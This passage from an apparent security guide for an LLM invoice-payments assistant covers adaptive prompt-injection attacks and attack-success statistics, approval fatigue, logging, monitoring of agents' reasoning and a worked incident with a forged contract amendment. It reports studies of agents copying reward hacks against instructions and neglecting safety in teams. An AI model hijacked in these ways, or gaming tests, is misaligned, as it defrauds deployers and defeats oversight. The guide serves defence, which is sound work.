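The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers wrote ten messages and sent each one 30 times, a message that failed once would probably fail again. In the worst case, they have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is 26%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that counting runs as separate episodes doesn't make them independent. To account for this, *PACE* (2026), which tests a permission system for agents, estimates uncertainty by resampling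 whole groups of attacks that share a task.

An attacker who learns from failure breaks the assumption more seriously. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds, given what the attacker learned from the earlier failures. Then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose each of an attacker's first 50 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. The attacker then notices that the assistant tends to follow text laid out as a remittance notice, and each of the next 50 attempts has a 5% chance. The probability that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds is about 93%, compared with about 10% if the attacker had learned nothing.

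The 1% bound therefore applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. A test report should state the number of runs, the number of distinct messages, how long the testers worked, and what they knew about the defences.

### NIST's hijacking tests of January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed early on how much the choice of attack affects test results. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

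The model was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the attacks. The 11% rate mainly reflected the model's resistance to attacks people already knew about. CAISI had developed the new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks it had held back, so the attackers had found a general weakness. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

These rates come from a model that is long out of date, but the method is still worth copying. The company's testers can develop attacks on half of their sample invoices and measure how often those attacks succeed on the other half. They can also borrow attacks that beat the most robust models in Gray Swan's competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these tended to work on weaker models too.

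CAISI also broke down its results by the attacker's goal. The average success rate was 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, but the individual rates differed widely. After 25 attempts at each goal, the average rose to only 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing. An average over the payments assistant's goals could likewise hide a successful payment fraud among many failed attempts at trivial goals.

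### Weaknesses in the benchmarks of 2026

AutoDojo automates part of what CAISI's testers did by hand. A language model writes an injection, and the benchmark tries it on several user requests and returns only the number of successes. The model then diagnoses why the best injections so far worked or failed, and writes another. After six rounds, attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time against a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the same agent.

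AutoDojo also shows that the wording of the user's request affects how often attacks succeed. A request can specify everything, leave details to a document ("pay the bill in this file") or leave the action itself to the document ("do everything on my to-do list"). On an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action to the document, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases for the other two kinds. A benchmark made up of precise requests would therefore underestimate the risk to a company whose staff write vague ones, such as "deal with this".

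The attacker's goal can also be too easy to spot. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests near-target injections, in which the attacker seeks a result close to the one the user requested. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 to an account. The ordinary attack is an instruction to change the user's password, while the near-target attacks are instructions to pay 51.0 or to set the start date one day later.

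On AgentDojo, with three attempts per case, ordinary attacks succeeded against seven models in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, while near-target attacks that sought an incorrect result succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 2.3% to 32.4%, even though the tests were fixed and nobody had adapted the attacks to it. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack as successful if the agent made the altered tool call, whereas an ordinary attack had to change the state of the simulated system. Some of the altered results would also do little harm to a real company.

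For the payments assistant, the equivalent attack changes Northgate's £4,800 to £4,850 or brings the payment date forward. Matching the amount against the purchase order would catch the changed amount but not the changed date. The testers should include changes like these among their attack goals, because a clerk is also less likely to notice them.

Even an adaptive attacker may leave many techniques untried. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, built an attacker that works through a catalogue of 34 techniques, such as fake error messages, role play and switching languages. On AgentDojo, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but its successes covered 21 of the techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successes involved a claim of authority. A company that tested with the trained attacker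 alone might fix its agent's response to false authority and wrongly conclude that the agent was secure.

Adapting doesn't always gain the attacker much. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI's fullest search, with up to 529 attempts at each, succeeded in 6. That is one or two more than competing attackers managed, which Damianakis and Psounis describe as a 20% to 50% improvement. They used a fairly small open model to write the attacks, so a stronger model might have done better. In *AgentRedBench*, the advantage of adapting over three attempts fell to about four percentage points when the test content contained an explicit instruction.

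ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies acknowledge that evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes of meaning, so testers should reword each attack and each user request several ways. If the attack success rate rises from 0% to 20% when "kindly update" replaces "please change", testers should report the higher figure and keep trying other wordings.

### Metrics that lack tested thresholds

Dehghantanha proposes several metrics that a deployer could calculate from an agent's logs. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent does something that its policy forbids:

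unsafe action rate = scenarios with a violation / all scenarios

The definition includes harmless scenarios as well as attacks, so the rate depends on the mix. Five violations in 100 attacks give a rate of 5%, but adding 400 ordinary invoices would lower it to 1%. The company should therefore calculate the rate for attacks alone, and separately for each goal.

Time to contain runs from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or a person stops it. Dehghantanha recommends measuring it in drills and reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. If the assistant could queue a payment every 30 seconds, a containment time of ten minutes would allow about 20 payments. Privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of steps between untrusted text and a privileged action. Every step counts equally by default, so three weak checks score better than one strong check.

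Nobody appears to have validated a threshold for any of these metrics. Dehghantanha describes the test software as conceptual and offers no data linking scores to later losses. A company can use the metrics to compare two versions of its own assistant, but it must set its own threshold based on the losses it can tolerate.

### Four stages for the payments assistant

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend progressive deployment, which means expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. OpenAI asks for an expansion gate, in which the company deploying an agent documents how it could fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval before expanding its reach. The table shows four stages based on this advice, with illustrative figures. Each stage keeps the permissions of the one before.

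| Stage | New permission | Largest effect before another decision | Evidence needed to enter | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search approved contracts, compare invoices with orders and show clerks the result | A clerk sees a wrong answer | Results on 200 past invoices match the clerks'; no tester retrieves another supplier's terms | A search returns a forbidden document |
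| Drafting | Save draft emails | A misleading draft waits for a clerk | Clerks rarely correct the facts; no tester gets confidential terms into a draft | A draft contains another supplier's terms |
| Bounded actions | Queue payments against open orders, to verified accounts, for a clerk to release | A wrong payment waits in the queue | No forbidden payment enters the queue in adaptive tests or direct calls | A payment enters the queue outside the limits |
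| Wider autonomy | The payments system releases matched invoices of up to £500 each, and £5,000 a day in total | £5,000 a day paid early, or for work nobody did | Clerks would have released nearly all such payments unchanged; staff can stop the assistant quickly in a drill | The system releases a payment that a clerk would have refused |

In the last stage, Northgate's £4,800 invoice still goes to a clerk, and the assistant can't change a bank account. If staff reviewed the automatic payments once a week, losses between reviews could not exceed £25,000.

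Before moving the assistant to the next stage, the company needs evidence of both ordinary reliability and resistance to attack. In four weeks the assistant would process about 8,000 documents. If clerks found 40 errors, the company could be fairly confident that the error rate was between 0.4% and 0.7%. But a stage without incidents is weak evidence of security, so it can't replace another round of testing.

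Moving the assistant up to a stage with wider access should require approval from the person who owns the risk, but any clerk who sees a forbidden payment should be able to move it back immediately. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A refused payment call isn't a reason to move the assistant back, because the limit worked, but a sudden increase in refusals is worth investigating.

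The agencies also want operators to be able to return to an earlier version known to have behaved well. This may be impossible with a hosted model, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The company can remove the assistant's permission to queue payments whichever model it uses, so it should rehearse that first.

### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. Dehghantanha also recommends continuous testing, because models, prompts and policies change often. Each test report should therefore identify the model version, prompts, policies and tools.

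| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | An attack that used to fail now works | The whole procedure, with newly adapted attacks |
| New tool, or a new action in an old one | The agent gains a consequential action or a dangerous combination | New goals for every path to the tool, plus direct calls |
| New data source | Outsiders' text reaches the model by another route | Every goal, with content planted in that source |
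| New or edited prompt | The model responds differently to outside text | Saved attacks, fresh rewordings and normal tasks |

A new model needs the full procedure even if its developer says it is more secure. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case at Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that users pasted. A company that tested only emails arriving through a tool would have seen an improvement and missed the new weakness.

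Saved attacks are useful for testing small changes because they take few resources to run and can show that something has got worse. Dehghantanha suggests blocking a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points on any attack route. With 100 trials per route, chance alone will produce such a rise in about one comparison in five if the true rate is 5% both before and after a change. The company should therefore rerun a failed comparison with more trials before it blames the change. But a single completed payment to an unverified account should block the release whatever the percentage, since the payments system should never allow one.

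### How good the evidence for staging is

The case for staged release rests on expert judgement. Neither ASD's ACSC nor OpenAI cites a trial comparing staged release with releasing an agent all at once. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge more generally that there isn't enough evidence on how to make agents safe and secure in practice, especially at the scale of a large company.

The argument for staging is still fairly strong, because it doesn't depend on predicting how the agent will fail. If the testers missed a weakness, the company will lose less when the assistant can only save drafts than when it can release payments. The drawback is that clerks keep doing work the assistant might have done safely from the start.

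The early stages are also better at revealing mistakes than attacks, because criminals may leave the assistant alone until it can queue payments.

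## Approval, monitoring and incident response

Once the payments assistant is in use, it will face some attacks the testers didn't try. A clerk can still refuse a bad payment before any money moves. If the clerk misses it, the company needs logs and alerts to find out what happened, and a rehearsed plan to limit the damage.

### Deciding what needs approval

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If the model decided, a hidden line in an invoice could lead it to treat a payment as routine and skip the clerk's approval. The company therefore puts the rule in the payments system, which holds every payment above £500 until a clerk releases it, whatever the model outputs. The agencies recommend basing such rules on an action's likely impact, how often it might go wrong and how easily someone could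 reverse it. Their examples of actions that need approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. If Priya approved payments by typing "yes" in the assistant's chat window, an attacker who controlled the assistant might be able to enter the same reply. She should instead release payments in the payments system, under her own login.

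OpenAI would show reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it changes and the destination, not merely the name of a familiar service. A prompt such as "Allow the payments tool to run?" gives Priya nothing to check. A more useful request for Northgate's invoice would contain:

- **Effect:** pay Northgate Cleaning £4,800 for October.
- **Destination:** the account ending 3107, which staff verified by phone in March.
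- **Basis:** an open order for £4,800, with nothing paid against it so far.
- **Source:** an email that arrived on 2 November from Northgate's usual address. No clerk asked for this payment.

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the actual tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading description. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software built the request from the call. The approval should cover only that payment. If the amount or account changes after Priya approves, the payments system should require her approval again.

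An accurate approval request can still leave out what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A payment of £4,800 to Northgate looks normal, but less so if someone changed Northgate's phone number last week and its bank account yesterday. The request should therefore list recent changes to the supplier's record.

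### How carefully people review requests

Approval only helps if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Most of the data on this comes from coding agents, which ask developers for permission before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports field data showing that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

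For an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't easily explain why the initial rate was so low. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Another is that the prompts told people too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

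People do better when they expect threats, but they still miss many. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though about 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew it was a test. About 7% approved everything. Another 35% caught every threat, but many of them did so partly by blocking a lot of safe commands. A clerk who hasn't seen a fraudulent invoice for a year would probably be less alert than these players, though also under less time pressure.

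Reports from ordinary use suggest that people eventually avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has earned users' trust.

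### The case for few approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. A reviewer can read five requests carefully, but by the three-hundredth routine request is likely to just keep clicking "approve", so requiring more approvals can make oversight worse.

Suppose 90 of the assistant's 400 daily documents lead to a payment, and a clerk has two hours a day for approvals. The clerk then has 80 seconds per payment. If the payments system automatically releases 50 small, fully matched payments within the £5,000 daily limit, the clerk has three minutes for each of the other 40, enough time to open the order and look at recent changes to the supplier's record. However, the company could lose up to £5,000 a day on payments nobody reviews.

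Enforced limits can also remove many approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing commands cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each step may also help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

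Another option is to let an automated check handle most requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only an automated check or repeated prompts, and that users may have little control over the check. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It let 116 commands through, of which the testers had refused only 6, so adding the same kind of human prompt after the check would have stopped few of them.

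Anthropic published these results while making the check its default, so it had a commercial reason to present the check favourably. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported from real use, partly because it didn't monitor file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

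For the payments assistant, fixed rules can do most of what an automated reviewer does for a coding agent, because software can compare a payment with an order exactly. The clerk's time should go to large payments, first payments to new suppliers and changes of bank details. To measure how well clerks review, staff could add a few fake payments each month that a clerk ought to refuse and that the payments system will never send. This advice is expert judgement, but the test would give the company better evidence about its clerks than any study of programmers.

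### Agents that check other agents

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a human also approve high-risk ones. They also suggest redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. The guidance includes no tests of these measures. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that a checking agent can be useful, but that asking a group of agents to watch one another is unreliable.

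*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with nine-agent teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

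With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then required reviewers to approve each piece of work. They tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone, and they also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these measures reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models.

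The agents' transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix harm they noticed outside their own part of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and attribute 84% of the gap in the sepsis task to it. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same remedy worked on every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap.

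Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents copy each other's cheating. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and their instructions forbade working around it. When agents worked alone on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

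He then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Warnings from an honest agent helped mainly if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat when it was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and Vaid mostly used one OpenAI model. Neither study included an outside attacker or a payment, so the results don't show how often a checking agent would stop a fraud.

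A checking agent for payments should be solely responsible for a narrow question, such as whether an invoice matches its order and contract, and should have written criteria for answering it. It should be able to hold a payment but not release one. The company should send rejected work to a clerk and keep it out of records that other agents read, although Vaid notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected work stops the spread. A checking agent that reads the original invoice also reads any instruction hidden in it, so the company should give the agent only the extracted fields.

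### What to log

Staff investigating a wrong payment need to trace it from the person who started the task to the money leaving the bank. The table applies OpenAI's minimum list to Northgate's invoice, with a few additions.

| What to record | Example | What staff can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the task | Mailbox software received the invoice; Priya opened it at 10:02 | On whose authority the agent acted |
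| Agent, version and task | Payments assistant, version 12, task 88120 | Which other tasks may have the same fault |
| Context, by reference | Hash of the email; record numbers of two contract passages | Which text could have influenced the call |
| Rules in force | Payment rules, version 7 | Whether the software applied the right limits |
| Tool call and destination | Queue £4,800 for the account ending 3107 | What the agent tried to do |
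| Checks and approvals | Order matched; Priya released the payment at 10:20 | Which control allowed or stopped it |
| Result and completed effect | The bank sent £4,800 at 16:00 | Whether any money moved |

All log entries for a task need the same task number, because they come from different systems. The harness can record the context and the tool call, but only the payments system can confirm what happened next. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. If the assistant's final message reports saving a draft but the payments system shows a new payment, someone should investigate. The assistant should have no write access to any of these logs, and a person should review any request to delete entries.

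Full logs use a lot of storage. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 tool calls a day, or 25 per document, and each call has a context of 100 kilobytes. Saving every context would take about 1 gigabyte a day, or 250 gigabytes over a working year. Most of that would be repeated text, because calls in the same task share much of their context. If the company stored each document once and logged only a reference of about 2 kilobytes per call, the log would grow by about 20 megabytes a day. The agencies warn that repetitive logs also make it harder to find the entries that matter.

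Privacy may be a bigger problem than the cost of storage. Invoices and emails contain names, phone numbers and bank details, and a searchable copy of them would itself be a tempting target. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action, while minimising or redacting sensitive content. The company might give investigators access to the original text only when they have an open case.

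Deleting logs too early can leave staff unable to trace an attack to its source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. With a 14-day log, staff could see the bad payment but not the document behind it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep references and decisions for a year and full text for 90 days, subject to the law on personal data. The exact periods are expert judgement.

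### Rules, baselines and failed calls

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend detecting unusual activity with rules or behavioural baselines. A rule describes something that should never or rarely happen, such as three payments to one supplier in a day. Rules are easy to explain and test, but they detect only what someone anticipated.

A baseline describes what the assistant normally does. If the assistant usually makes about 25 calls per document and searches only one supplier's contracts, software can raise an alert when it makes 90 calls or when its searches return far more text than usual. This can reveal an attack nobody anticipated. It also produces alerts at the end of the financial year, after a model update and whenever a supplier sends an unusual document. An attacker who changes the assistant's behaviour slowly may shift the baseline too.

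Failed calls are often the most useful signal, because routine work should seldom produce them. If the payments system rejects a £7,800 payment against an order for £4,800, either someone has made a mistake or something has misled the agent. The agent's next action is also informative. For example, a rejected payment followed by a draft email asking a clerk to pay manually deserves immediate attention. The agencies likewise prioritise reviewing cases in which a control or a person blocked the agent.

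A company can also plant decoys such as canary tokens, which are fake credentials or records that no legitimate task uses, so any use of one raises an alarm. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calls decoys one of the cheapest and clearest ways to detect automated attackers, since an agent issuing thousands of commands may touch one within the first hour. That advice concerns attacks by AI agents, but a decoy might also reveal a hijacked assistant. For example, the company could create a fictitious supplier with no contracts or orders and raise an alarm if the assistant tries to open its record.

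### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 tool calls a day, and one call every ten days is hostile. That is about 25 a year, within the range that the web and résumé figures suggested for hostile documents. Suppose also that the detector catches every hostile call and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over ten days it examines 100,000 calls and produces

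1 true alarm + 0.01 × 99,999 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Staff would face about 100 alarms a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. They would soon stop checking the alarms carefully, as developers do with permission prompts.

In general, if *h* is the share of calls that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile calls the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

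P(hostile | alarm) = *sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Because *h* is so small here, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Reducing *s* from 100% to 90% barely changes the result, while reducing *f* from 1% to 0.01% cuts false alarms to about ten for each real one. Few general-purpose detectors come close to a false-alarm rate that low. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.4% for its automated check, which would still mean about 400 false alarms in ten days.

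Examining fewer calls is easier than building a detector that good. A detector that checks only the 90 payment calls a day examines 900 in ten days and wrongly flags about nine, so a hostile payment would be one of about ten alarms. The detector would miss attacks through the assistant's other tools, but those tools can do less harm. Reviewing refused calls also narrows the search. If honest mistakes cause three refusals a day, or 30 in ten days, staff can review every refusal, including any attack that the payments system blocked.

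The remaining alarms can still be useful without a person reading each one. Software can group them by task and show a clerk only the tasks with several different warnings, or save the alarms for an investigation. An alarm can also trigger a response that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as holding the payment until the next morning.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise monitoring this reasoning, along with tool calls and memory, and flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. If the assistant's reasoning mentions an instruction in an invoice to change a bank account, a monitor could pause the task before the model makes any tool calls. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December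 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Vaid notes that visible reasoning can also leave out what caused a model's behaviour.

The company can still look for clues in the agent's reasoning and hold a payment when a passage seems suspicious, but innocent-looking reasoning is not a good reason to release one. Tool-call logs and bank records are firmer evidence because ordinary software produces them.

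### Preparing for an incident

OpenAI defines an agent incident as any failure or misuse that has an unauthorised effect or could plausibly have had one. This covers hidden instructions, stolen credentials and plain mistakes, so it suits the payments company. It also includes blocked attacks, which staff can investigate before anyone loses money.

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) says they focus particularly on unreleased models and those that run with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

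The ten practices are a useful checklist for the payments company, although it can't adopt their definition of a control incident, which excludes prompt injection. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include severity scores, drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems. For example, Northgate should know whom to call if it notices a strange email from the assistant.

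Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, lists four things a company should do before an incident. It should catalogue the agent's identities and credentials, map the agent's data flows, including its retrieval sources, document how the agent might fail, and draw up one decision tree for containment. The tree should show which parts staff can switch off without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the assistant, staff might be able to switch off payments at once because clerks can enter urgent ones by hand.

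OpenAI also recommends rehearsing incident response before giving an agent broad autonomy. The drills should include a compromised tool and an attempt to send sensitive data outside the company. Automated responses should be limited to containment steps that staff have approved in advance, such as pausing one task. People should decide how to handle serious or unclear cases.

### One incident from alert to report

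Suppose Northgate sends a November invoice for £7,800. The assistant tries to pay it, but the order is for £4,800, so the payments system rejects the call. The assistant tries again, and the harness ends the task after the second rejection. An alert goes to Marcus, the manager on duty.

Marcus opens the log and finds that Amendment 3 was in the assistant's context. A hurried colleague had accepted the forged amendment into the contract store three weeks earlier. The refusals prevented this overpayment, but the document may already have affected other work.

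Marcus stops every running task that involves Northgate and blocks new ones. He also removes the assistant's permission to queue payments until he knows more. The assistant can still draft replies to other suppliers, so the company doesn't lose a day's work.

OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate steps, because the credentials may remain valid after the task stops, and revoking them doesn't stop work already under way. Marcus has the token service stop issuing payment credentials and cancel those it has already issued. He then checks that the payments system rejects one of the cancelled credentials. If the company had given the assistant a password valid for a year, he would also have to find every place that stored it.

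To check the amendment's effects, Marcus searches for its record number and finds six answers that relied on it. After one of them, a clerk raised a £7,800 order for October and another clerk released the payment two weeks ago, so the company has overpaid Northgate by £3,000. The assistant's log alone would not have shown the order or the payment, because people took both steps. Marcus also cancels a payment still in the queue, since revoking the assistant's credentials doesn't remove it. He then confirms from network and email logs that no confidential terms left the company.

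The company phones Northgate on the number already on file. Northgate has never seen the amendment, but its finance system shows the extra £3,000, so it agrees to return the money. It also finds that an unknown person has been using one of its mailboxes. If the payment had gone to a criminal's account, the company would have had to contact its bank before doing almost anything else.

**Cleaning the store and memory.** Before deleting anything, Marcus saves a protected copy of the amendment, its upload record and the relevant logs. Staff then use the amendment's record number to delete everything derived from it. If the company had left long-term memory on, they would also delete any note that Northgate charges £7,800. Finally, they rerun the original query to check that the false fee no longer appears.

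**Restoring the assistant.** The company corrects the October order and changes the procedure that let the forgery in, requiring a phone call before anyone accepts a contract amendment. Testers add the attack to their saved set and try variations of it. The assistant returns at the drafting stage and can queue payments again only after it passes those tests. The incident plan should state these conditions in advance, because staff may be under pressure to resume quickly as invoices pile up.

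OpenAI would base an incident's severity on what changed, what remains active and which other deployments may be exposed. In this case, the report would record a completed overpayment of £3,000 and a blocked one of the same size, with no known data leak. Northgate needs the details to secure its mailbox, and the insurer and police may want them too. If personal data had leaked, the law might also require a report to a regulator within a fixed time. The internal report should include the colleague's mistaken approval but not treat it as the only cause, because the clerks had also relied on the assistant's answer without opening the contract.

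## Additional requirements where a failure can injure people

The payments company can recover its £3,000 from Northgate, but if an agent helps run a water-treatment plant or a hospital, a similar mistake could injure people. The controls described so far still apply. Safety engineers add further requirements, some of which conflict with ordinary security practice.

### Where safety and security differ

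Threat modelling covers what an attacker could reach, but people can also be injured when there is no attacker and no broken part. Safety engineers therefore start with the injury and look for every way it could happen. For example, an assistant at a water plant might correctly quote a genuine manual that was written before the plant replaced its equipment. If the operator follows that advice, the water could harm people.

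Stopping can also be dangerous. Marcus could safely suspend the assistant's payments because most invoices can wait until the next day. But if a pump stops adding disinfectant, untreated water soon enters the pipes. Closing the whole plant cuts off homes, hospitals and fire hydrants. Engineers therefore define a safe state for each situation, which sometimes means running at the last verified setting while a person takes over.

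A safety function, the part of a system that prevents or limits an injury, must not depend on the component it guards. Suppose an assistant proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 proposals, and a separate limiter misses one dangerous dose in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose gets through about once in a million proposals. If both take their settings from the same manual, an error in it can make both fail, and the rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

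### CISA's guidance on operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and fire alarms. On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

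Language models can hallucinate, so CISA and ASD's ACSC write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. The agencies add that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment and software operating correctly.

The agencies place AI uses on the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels. Field devices such as sensors are at level 0, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer that the plant's network push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no lasting connection into the plant. An attacker who hijacked the assistant would then have no direct route to a pump.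 However, the assistant would be working from a copy of the data, which may be out of date.

The agencies' advice on human oversight depends on how much the AI system controls. If it only makes recommendations, staff can handle them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. The agencies therefore advise limiting direct control without a human in the loop, and using safety thresholds or readings from another sensor to bring a person in. That person may still approve proposals without checking them, as users of coding agents often do.

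The agencies also want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning AI-enabled processes to conventional automation or manual operation. They ask that safety and incident procedures cover failures of the AI system and ways to bypass it. But staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as their own senses or a separate temperature sensor. At a water plant, staff could test a sample with a hand-held chlorine meter.

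The guidance rests entirely on expert judgement, and its example business case, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly designed for ordinary IT, that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

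### A water-treatment assistant analysed with STPA

In their guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding hazards, its security version, STPA-Sec, and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. They argue that risks in agent systems often arise from interactions between components, which a review of each component alone can miss.

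Suppose a plant supplies a town with 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and disinfects it with a chlorine solution. A retrieval-augmented assistant searches manuals and maintenance notes, reads exported sensor data and proposes a rate for the dosing pump. An operator decides whether to enter that rate into the control system. The figures below are illustrative and not dosing advice.

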